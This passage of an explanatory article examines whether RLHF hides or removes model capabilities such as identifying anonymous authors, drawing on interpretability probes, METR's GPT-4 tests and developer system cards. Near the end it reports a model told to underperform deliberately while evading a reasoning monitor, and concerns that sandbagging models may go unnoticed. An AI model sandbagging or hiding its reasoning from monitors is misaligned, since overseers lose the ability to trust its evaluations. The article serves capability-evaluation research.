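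The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions were also strong, at roughly twice the normal length of the activations. Strengthening the feature therefore shows that it can cause refusals, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. Removing the feature is better evidence of that, because the refusals that disappeared had occurred without any intervention.

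The features also affect recall. Parts of the network called attention heads copy facts from the position of a name to the position where the answer begins. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature, these heads paid less attention to the name, even if the model knew the person. A mechanism that causes refusals can therefore also interfere with recall. If the same happens with authors, an assistant whose knowledge is undamaged could still score lower, even on a forced-choice test.

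These experiments gave the model a name and asked for facts, the reverse of author identification. The difference might explain why Claude tells Patrick Stevens that it doesn't know who he is but can name him from his prose. His name might activate an unknown-entity feature that his unsigned prose does not. Researchers could check this in an open-weight model by comparing the feature's activity on a little-known writer's name and on that writer's unsigned text.

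### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much more a model knows than it expresses. They define knowledge through ranking. For one question, they collect right and wrong answers, give each a score computed from the model, and calculate

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all right–wrong pairs)

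Under a given scoring method, a model knows the answer perfectly if K is 1. The external scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of producing the answer or of calling it true when asked. The internal score comes from a probe that predicts from the activations whether an answer is right. A model has hidden knowledge if its average K is higher under the internal score than under every external score.

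Gemma was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine called B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent and "Volvo" only 1 percent. The two right answers and four wrong ones formed eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma's probability of producing each answer ranked the right one higher in three pairs, asking Gemma whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

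Gekhman and colleagues tested three open-weight models on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and the writers of named works. They drew 1,000 answers to each question and added the right one if it hadn't appeared. On average, K was 40 percent higher with the probe than with the best external score, with the difference ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma.

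In 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Such answers limit how much repeated sampling can improve accuracy. The models' usual answers were right 21.2 percent of the time. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy to 23.7 percent, and adding the right answer to the samples when it was missing raised it to 32.0 percent.

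The probe probably didn't learn the facts from its own training, because it was tested on different questions. When the model's most likely answer was right, the training data paired it with a wrong answer drawn at random. If this led the probe to score likely answers higher, it would have put the right answers that the model never produced at a disadvantage. But Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording of each question and three external scores. Their definition compares the probe with every possible external score, so a better prompt might reduce the measured gap.

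The gap need not come from RLHF. The study tested three fine-tuned models and no base models, and a base model might have a similar gap, because judging a proposed answer is often easier than producing it. The large difference between Gemma and Llama also shows that fine-tuning alone doesn't determine the size of the gap. If the same test on a base model and the assistant trained from it showed a gap of 15 percent before fine-tuning and 40 percent after, with the internal score unchanged, fine-tuning would have hidden knowledge without removing it.

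### Why a readable signal may be of no use to the model

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Suppose researchers train a probe on a model's activations for texts by twenty writers, and it learns to tell the writers apart. The activations contain traces of every word and punctuation mark, and older methods can identify authors from word counts alone. The probe may therefore have learned the styles from those traces, without using anything the model had learned about the writers.

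*Represented but misread* (2026) guards against part of this problem. It trained probes for authorship information on the base and final versions of six model families. It then trained similar classifiers on short sequences of characters and words, on 14 statistics such as sentence length, and on the model's word vectors before any processing. There is reason to think the network has added something only if a probe beats these classifiers. The study's thesis, according to its subtitle, is that post-training changes how language models read out what they represent. If that holds for named authors, a model could seem to lose the ability to identify them while the signal in its activations stays the same.

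A probe's results also depend on the negative examples used to train it. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) trained probes to tell a user's writing from neutral, model-generated text for the same task. The probes did better in later layers, which the paper takes as evidence that those layers represent the user's style. But such a probe could succeed by recognising human writing in general, without distinguishing one person from another.

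Researchers could adapt Gekhman and colleagues' design to build a better test for author identification. They could give the model a text together with a candidate's name, train a probe to recognise correct pairings for one set of authors, and test the probe on different authors. The probe couldn't have learned the new authors' styles in training, so a good score would mean that the model had connected the texts with their authors' names.

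Even then, the model might be unable to say the name. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to find out which internal information a model can put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at layer ℓ affects the final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

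Here h_ℓ is the vector at layer ℓ, and h_final is the vector at the final layer for the same token or a later one. Combining J_ℓ with the network's output weights gives a direction for each vocabulary token. An activation's component along that direction measures how strongly it disposes the model to output that token, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for the set of vectors that can be built from a few of these directions.

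They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 by asking it to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They then swapped the chosen item's internal vector with another item's. Only 6 to 7 percent of the variance of a typical concept vector lay in the J-space. Swapping that part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the other part, scaled to the same strength, did so in only 5 percent, and this smaller effect disappeared when they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space. A probe could therefore read a concept clearly from a part of the activations that has almost no effect on what the model reports.

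A model can also use a property without having the property's name available. In another test, Claude read a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. Claude supplied one, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when Claude was asked for the part of speech. A model might similarly use an author's style to predict the next word without having the author's name available. Asking "Who wrote this?" might then bring the name into the J-space, or the model might have no link from the style to the name.

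A model may still be able to give a name that is missing from the J-space. Anthropic reports in its summary of the work that Claude could still recall simple facts and speak fluently when researchers kept it from using the J-space. The basic lens also covers only words that are single tokens, and many authors' names take several. Gurnee and colleagues compared a base model with its fine-tuned version, though not on author identification. They found that after fine-tuning, reactions suited to an assistant, such as safety concerns, appeared in the J-space while the model was still reading the user's message.

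### A proposal for measuring knowledge of authors

Gwern has proposed a way to measure what a model has learned about writers without asking it for names. *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* points out that sampling can reveal knowledge in a model but can't rule it out. He suggests running many texts by one author through the model and using a sparse autoencoder to list the features active on each. He would then drop the features that vary with the topic and keep the rest as a "persona" of the author. He hasn't reported any results.

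Researchers could then fix one author's persona in the network and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting another author's text. Gwern gives 0.01 bits per character as a hypothetical result. Over a 1,000-character comment, that adds up to 10 bits, so the model would assign the comment about 1,000 times as much probability with the right persona as with the wrong one. Gwern also suggests asking the model questions while the persona is fixed, such as where it comes from, to reveal facts about the author that nobody had thought to test.

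Running this test on a base model and its assistant could show whether fine-tuning had reduced the model's use of information about authors. The same dictionary might work for both, since Du and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues in which autoencoders trained on a base model could reconstruct the activations of its chat version. The main difficulty is that forcing features to stay active can make any model worse at prediction, whoever wrote the text. Researchers would need to compare the wrong author's persona with the right one at the same strength, and to use authors who write about the same subjects.

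## Which version of a model to test, and how

Most testers can't inspect a model's activations and have to judge it by its answers, so they need to decide which version to test. A developer may have a base model, the assistant it releases, and a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse them. The three can score very differently on the same task, and safety researchers disagree about which one to use in capability tests.

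### The dispute over base models

The main arguments appear in *Run evals on base models too*, a 2024 Alignment Forum post, and in the replies to it. The post's author worried that Google DeepMind ran its capability tests only on models that had been through RLHF or similar training. The author argued that this training teaches a model to stop displaying some abilities but doesn't guarantee that they are gone.

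The author compares this to a chess program whose trainers reward it for giving them a hard game but punish it whenever it wins. The program would learn to lose, and an ordinary test would give it a low rating. But losing narrowly to players of every level would take great skill at chess. Testing the version from before this training would show how far the low rating understates that skill.

RLHF might also strengthen a skill while hiding it, a related problem the author had no answer to. Testing the base model wouldn't help, because it would have less of the skill.

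One commenter thought the post was mostly wrong about programming and other skills that companies want to sell, since developers use fine-tuning to strengthen those. They thought the concern was serious for tasks such as cybercrime, where an assistant might refuse or not try hard. But base models do badly on long, open-ended tasks even with heavy prompting, so the commenter recommended testing a helpful-only model instead. The post's author agreed that a helpful-only model would score higher than the base model, possibly much higher, but was uneasy about anyone training one.

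Another commenter pointed out that skills such as chess appear in pretraining data mostly in running text, not in conversations. A skill that comes mainly from pretraining should therefore be clearest when the model is continuing text.

The first commenter's argument doesn't apply well to author identification. Companies don't market assistants for their ability to identify anonymous writers, and some may discourage it for privacy reasons, so we can't assume that fine-tuning will strengthen this skill the way it strengthens programming.

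### METR's test of GPT-4's base model

The commenters' main evidence against base models came from *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements* (METR, 2024). METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, ran several versions of GPT-4 as agents on 195 tasks, including repairing servers, solving programming puzzles and answering difficult science questions. The model chose an action, such as running a command, then a simple program showed it the result and prompted it for the next action.

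The base model succeeded on 5 percent of the tasks (±2 points), even though METR had added examples of agent behaviour to its prompt. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 succeeded on 30 percent (±6 points) with the same simple program. METR got a similar gain by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its most elaborate agent.

The base model's 5 percent score is a poor measure of what it had learned. Questions from GPQA, a science test that normally offers four answer choices per question, made up a fifth of the total weight. If METR kept that format, guessing at random on those questions and failing everything else would also average 5 percent. The base model had surely learned enough science to do better than guessing, so it probably often failed to work through the steps and submit an answer.

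Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If a task takes 30 steps and one badly formed command ruins it, a model that forms each command correctly 95 percent of the time will finish about 21 percent of such tasks, while one that does so 99 percent of the time will finish about 74 percent. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, but training a model to follow instructions still helps at every step.

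METR spent only a day or two improving the base model's prompts and thought better results were likely possible. It also included some groups of tasks only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, a tuned model, had succeeded on at least one task in the group, which could have widened the gap between tuned and base models. But a base model would need very large gains to catch up, so METR's result is good evidence against using one for long tasks without further training. It isn't evidence about naming an author, which can require only a single prediction at the end of a text.

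### Matching the version to the skill

In chess, Dynomight found a large gap between OpenAI's models that didn't appear in other companies' models, so closeness to text prediction doesn't settle the question either. *Rauno's Shortform* adds that many of GPT-4's losses to GPT-3.5 Instruct came from illegal moves, so they may reflect how GPT-4 kept track of the board in that format more than how well it judged positions.

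The best version to test therefore depends on the skill and on what the tester wants to know.

| What the tester wants to know | Version to test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What pretraining taught the model about a skill close to text prediction, such as naming an author | Base model | A badly laid-out prompt can hide the skill |
| How well the model could do a long task if it didn't refuse | Helpful-only model | Fine-tuning may already have damaged some skills |
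| What users will encounter | Deployed model, with its usual instructions and filters | Refusals and filters can hide the skill |

The weakness in the second row matters most for whether RLHF removes capabilities. A helpful-only model has also been fine-tuned, usually on data that includes example dialogues. If those dialogues made the model worse at recognising authors, both the helpful-only version and the released assistant would be affected. Equal scores would show that refusal training hadn't lowered the assistant's score, but not that the skill had survived fine-tuning intact. A tester would also need the base model to check that.

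### What developers test now

Early tests gave language models a few solved examples and let them continue. The RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes how this changed after instruction tuning, and then RLHF, produced models that answer questions directly. Many newer tests only ask a question, which puts a base model at a disadvantage unless the tester rewrites the prompt.

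Developers now describe their testing in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company tried various prompts and tools when it tested Astra for dangerous capabilities. Because Astra refuses some questions about biology, OpenAI also calculated the model's scores with every refusal counted as a right answer. It compared both the original and adjusted scores with thresholds based on how well human experts do.

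| Biology test | Score | Score with refusals counted as right | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge rarely written down | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Whether Astra passes the threshold in the third test depends on how refusals are scored. The test has 60 questions, so the two percentages correspond to 38 right answers and 16 questions on which Astra refused or held back part of the answer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. By that method, Astra would score 38 out of 44, or 86 percent.

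For more advanced biology, OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version of Astra. Removing the refusals made little difference. On predicting how mutations affect a protein, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40. On a test about how viruses enter cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary one 0.42. Both versions fell below OpenAI's thresholds of 0.60 and 0.75, so refusals evidently weren't the reason. The first result shows that a helpful-only model doesn't always score highest, and OpenAI sensibly reports the higher of the two scores.

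In cybersecurity, access rules had a much larger effect. Under its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a program demonstrating a security flaw, compared with 92 percent under Daybreak Blue, an access tier for security defenders. A tester with ordinary access could easily have concluded that the model lacked the skill.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 at several points in training, using several versions with broad safety training, several helpful-only versions and the final release candidate. According to a passage the blogger Zvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic also drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its dangerous-capability tests and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for refusals, deliberate errors and low effort. The sample included transcripts from a helpful-only version.

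Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a campaign of online manipulation by itself. The fully trained model refused, which left open whether it could have done so. The helpful-only version tried but fell well short of running one by itself, so in this case the refusal wasn't hiding the full ability.

Developers sometimes apply one model's test results to another. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5's performance against malicious attacks as applying to Claude Fable 5. This is reasonable only if the differences between the models don't affect the behaviour being tested. METR was stricter in 2024, when it left GPT-4 Turbo out of its comparison because the model probably had a different base model. In author identification, even two models with the same base could perform very differently if only one had learned to avoid naming people.

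Outside testers depend on what the developer gives them. OpenAI gave SecureBio a helpful-only version of Astra and, during capability tests, turned off the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The UK's AI Security Institute had limited time with Astra and couldn't complete its agent tests of how well humans can monitor the model.

Readers of these documents also need to check what "base model" means. In one table, OpenAI uses the term for the finished Astra when it is given no extra instructions about when to ask for the user's approval.

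### Why a score is a lower bound

A good score shows that a model can do at least that well. To make this precise, write s(e) for the model's expected score under an elicitation method e, such as a prompt, a set of tools or a short course of training. Its capability C is the highest score that any method could achieve within a fixed budget of computing time and training data:

C = max s(e), taken over all methods e within the budget

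Testers try only some of these methods, so their best result can't exceed C and may fall well below it. The definition needs a budget because, with enough training data, a tester could teach the model the skill from scratch.

OpenAI describes its evaluations of Astra as a lower bound because further prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different tools might bring out more. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* measures such improvements as the multiple of training compute that would have had the same effect. If a new tool helps a model as much as five times the training compute would have, the gain is 5. New tools can raise a model's performance long after its developer has finished testing it.

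A score can also be too high. OpenAI describes a test in which Astra failed to exploit the intended software flaw but used a different published flaw in the same software from memory. In a biology test, some unfinished models inferred from a variable name containing "single_true" that each question had only one right answer. A file name that includes a writer's initials could inflate the score on an authorship test in the same way.

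Trying many prompts adds another upward bias. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 50 percent, and a tester tries each on 200 texts. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 57 percent by luck. The tester should therefore run the best prompt again on new texts before reporting its score.

To argue that a score is close to the ceiling, a tester needs several methods with different weaknesses to agree. Agreement among ten wordings of the same chat question is weak evidence, because they may all fail for the same reason. The evidence is stronger if the chat question, a text-completion prompt and a forced choice all indicate the same level of knowledge.

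The tester also needs to show that brief training adds nothing. METR gave its GPT-4 agent better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose among possible actions, but the agent's success rate rose only from 30 to 38 percent, which was not statistically significant. METR took this as some evidence that large gains were hard to find, but still expected substantial room for improvement. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and hadn't tried training the agent on human demonstrations.

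Training matters most if a model might be underperforming on purpose, because such a model could do badly on every prompt. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong. This shows that ordinary-looking reasoning is poor evidence of full effort, though it doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being told to.

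An analysis from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raises a similar objection to tests of whether models could secretly undermine safety assessments. Models may recognise that they are being tested, testers may fail to draw out the models' full ability, and deliberate underperformance could go unnoticed. Brief training is a useful check because it recovered most of the hidden skill in many of the experiments with password-locked models.

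### Testing author identification

For author identification, a tester should start with the base model. The prompt can contain a few other texts with their bylines, then the text being tested, then "Author:". The tester should try several layouts, such as a blog post and a forum comment. For each text, the tester records the probability of the right name and samples perhaps 100 continuations, in case the model identifies the author by a username the tester hadn't thought of.

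The next version to test is a helpful-only model. If the developer hasn't made one, the tester can fine-tune the base model on ordinary instruction-following examples that contain no refusals, as one commenter on the forum post proposed. This version can reason at length and produce a ranked list of names, which may help identify little-known writers. If it does worse than the base model, the tester should also try the base model's prompt on it before concluding that fine-tuning damaged the ability.

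Testers should ask the deployed model the plain question a user would ask, with its usual instructions in place, and count refusals separately from wrong names. Suppose the model names the right author for 15 texts out of 100, names the wrong author for 10 and declines on 75. Its score is 15 percent if refusals count as wrong, 60 percent if they are left out, and 90 percent if they count as right. The 60 percent probably overstates the model's ability, because a model is likely to decline more often when it doesn't recognise the writer.

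A forced choice among four names on each of the 75 declined texts would narrow this range. Suppose the model picks the right name for 30 of them. If it either recognises the author or guesses at random, it recognised about 15 and guessed correctly on another 15 of the remaining 60. Adding the 15 it named freely gives about 30 texts out of 100. That may still overstate how many authors it could name without a list.

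Last, the tester briefly fine-tunes the helpful-only model on a few hundred texts by other writers, with the correct names as answers, then repeats the forced-choice test on the original authors. If the model's best score rises only from 62 to 63 percent, 62 percent is probably close to the best it can do. If it rises to 75 percent, the earlier prompts missed much of the model's ability, and the tester should keep looking. Part of the rise could be new learning, so the base model should get the same training before the tester compares the two.

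Outsiders can follow this whole procedure only with open-weight models. METR tested GPT-4's base model in 2024, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep their recent base models closed. If a closed assistant names 5 percent of authors, an outsider can conclude only that it can name at least that many. Without releasing their base models, developers could run researchers' texts through them and publish the probability of each author's name.
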